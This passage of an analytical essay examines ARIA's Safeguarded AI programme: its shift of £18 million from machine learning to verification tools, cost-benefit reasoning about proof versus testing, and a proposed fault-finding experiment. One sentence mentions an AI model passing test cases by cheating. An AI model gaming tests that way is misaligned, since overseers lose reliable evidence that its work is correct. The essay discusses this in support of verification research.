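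| By May 2026 | Ammann succeeds Dalrymple as director, and he becomes an adviser | Dalrymple decided to change roles |
| May 2026 | The new thesis confirms that £18 million has moved from machine learning to tools | The tools can become more ambitious and arrive sooner |
| Until 1 July 2026 | ARIA invites applications for work on security-critical software and hardware | To find out which ambitious systems people can verify today |

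In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why the machine-learning area ended. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he saw less value in paying a team to develop the same abilities. When applications for the area's second phase were about to close, he told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not select "zero successful teams". The chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed that they should.

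The £18 million is about 30 per cent of the budget. Moving it to tools makes sense if general AI models can draft world models and search for certificates without special training. The move would lower $C_F$ for everyone who uses the tools, especially since ARIA makes them open source by default. A developer who gets a certificate checker for free can leave the cost of developing it out of her comparison, but ARIA has to include it.

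Other changes lower the value ARIA can expect from success. In its May 2026 thesis, ARIA concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient. ARIA also says that events have refuted one of its original hypotheses, that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available, which matters because a gatekeeper offers no protection from an AI system that its owner runs without one.

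The turn to computer security probably makes proof more likely, because a program is already a formal object and its verifiers need much less of a world model than the island's engineer does. The thesis cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified components withstood prolonged attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carries people. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in November 2025 was a verified firewall for the connections between parts of the infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. These connections used to have their own wires and now use the internet.

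However, the same change weakens the argument for the fallback. If nobody can verify the firewall, its developers can still test it with random and hostile inputs, but they could have done that without ARIA's tools. $H$ and $T$ are then almost equal, so only proof could justify the extra investment. A programme that had kept its physical applications would have produced models of grids and supply chains, which are more useful to testers because they are harder to get elsewhere.

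ARIA has never justified the programme by what its parts would find in tests. It promised guarantees in the original thesis, and in the new one it promises formally verified products "at unprecedented speed and scale". The new thesis presents counterexamples as a way to help the search for certificates and to help people audit specifications. In the interview, Dalrymple presents proof as the better way to train AI models, because a program can pass a few test cases by cheating, while a proof has to cover every case. The call that closed in July includes a track for "adversarial evaluation", but the call is about what people can verify, so the track is presumably meant for attacking the verified components.

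The thesis gives one figure for the possible benefits. It seeks applications that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year once they are mature. One that brought in £200 million a year for ten years would be worth £2 billion, so with a 3 per cent chance of success the expected benefit would cover the £59 million. But this calculation attributes the application's whole value to the programme. If ordinary testing could secure 90 per cent of that value, only £200 million would depend on the formal parts, and the chance of success would have to be about 30 per cent to cover the same cost.

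The British government also funds direct testing, which makes a direct harness a real alternative. The Straits Times reports that the government announced a further £120 million for AISI in October 2026. That is about twice the budget of ARIA's entire programme, but the comparison doesn't show which approach is the better investment, because AISI does more than test models and the newspaper doesn't say how many years the money will cover.

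A funder could measure the difference between $H$ and $T$ at moderate cost. It could take one grid controller, have an independent group plant 20 faults in it, and give two teams the same budget and deadline. One team would search in a formal world model, and the other would build whatever simulator it liked. The funder would then count the planted faults each team found and the false alarms each reported. The result would apply only to that kind of controller, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. But it would replace a guess about $H$ with a measurement, and ARIA could run the experiment without waiting to see whether proofs scale.
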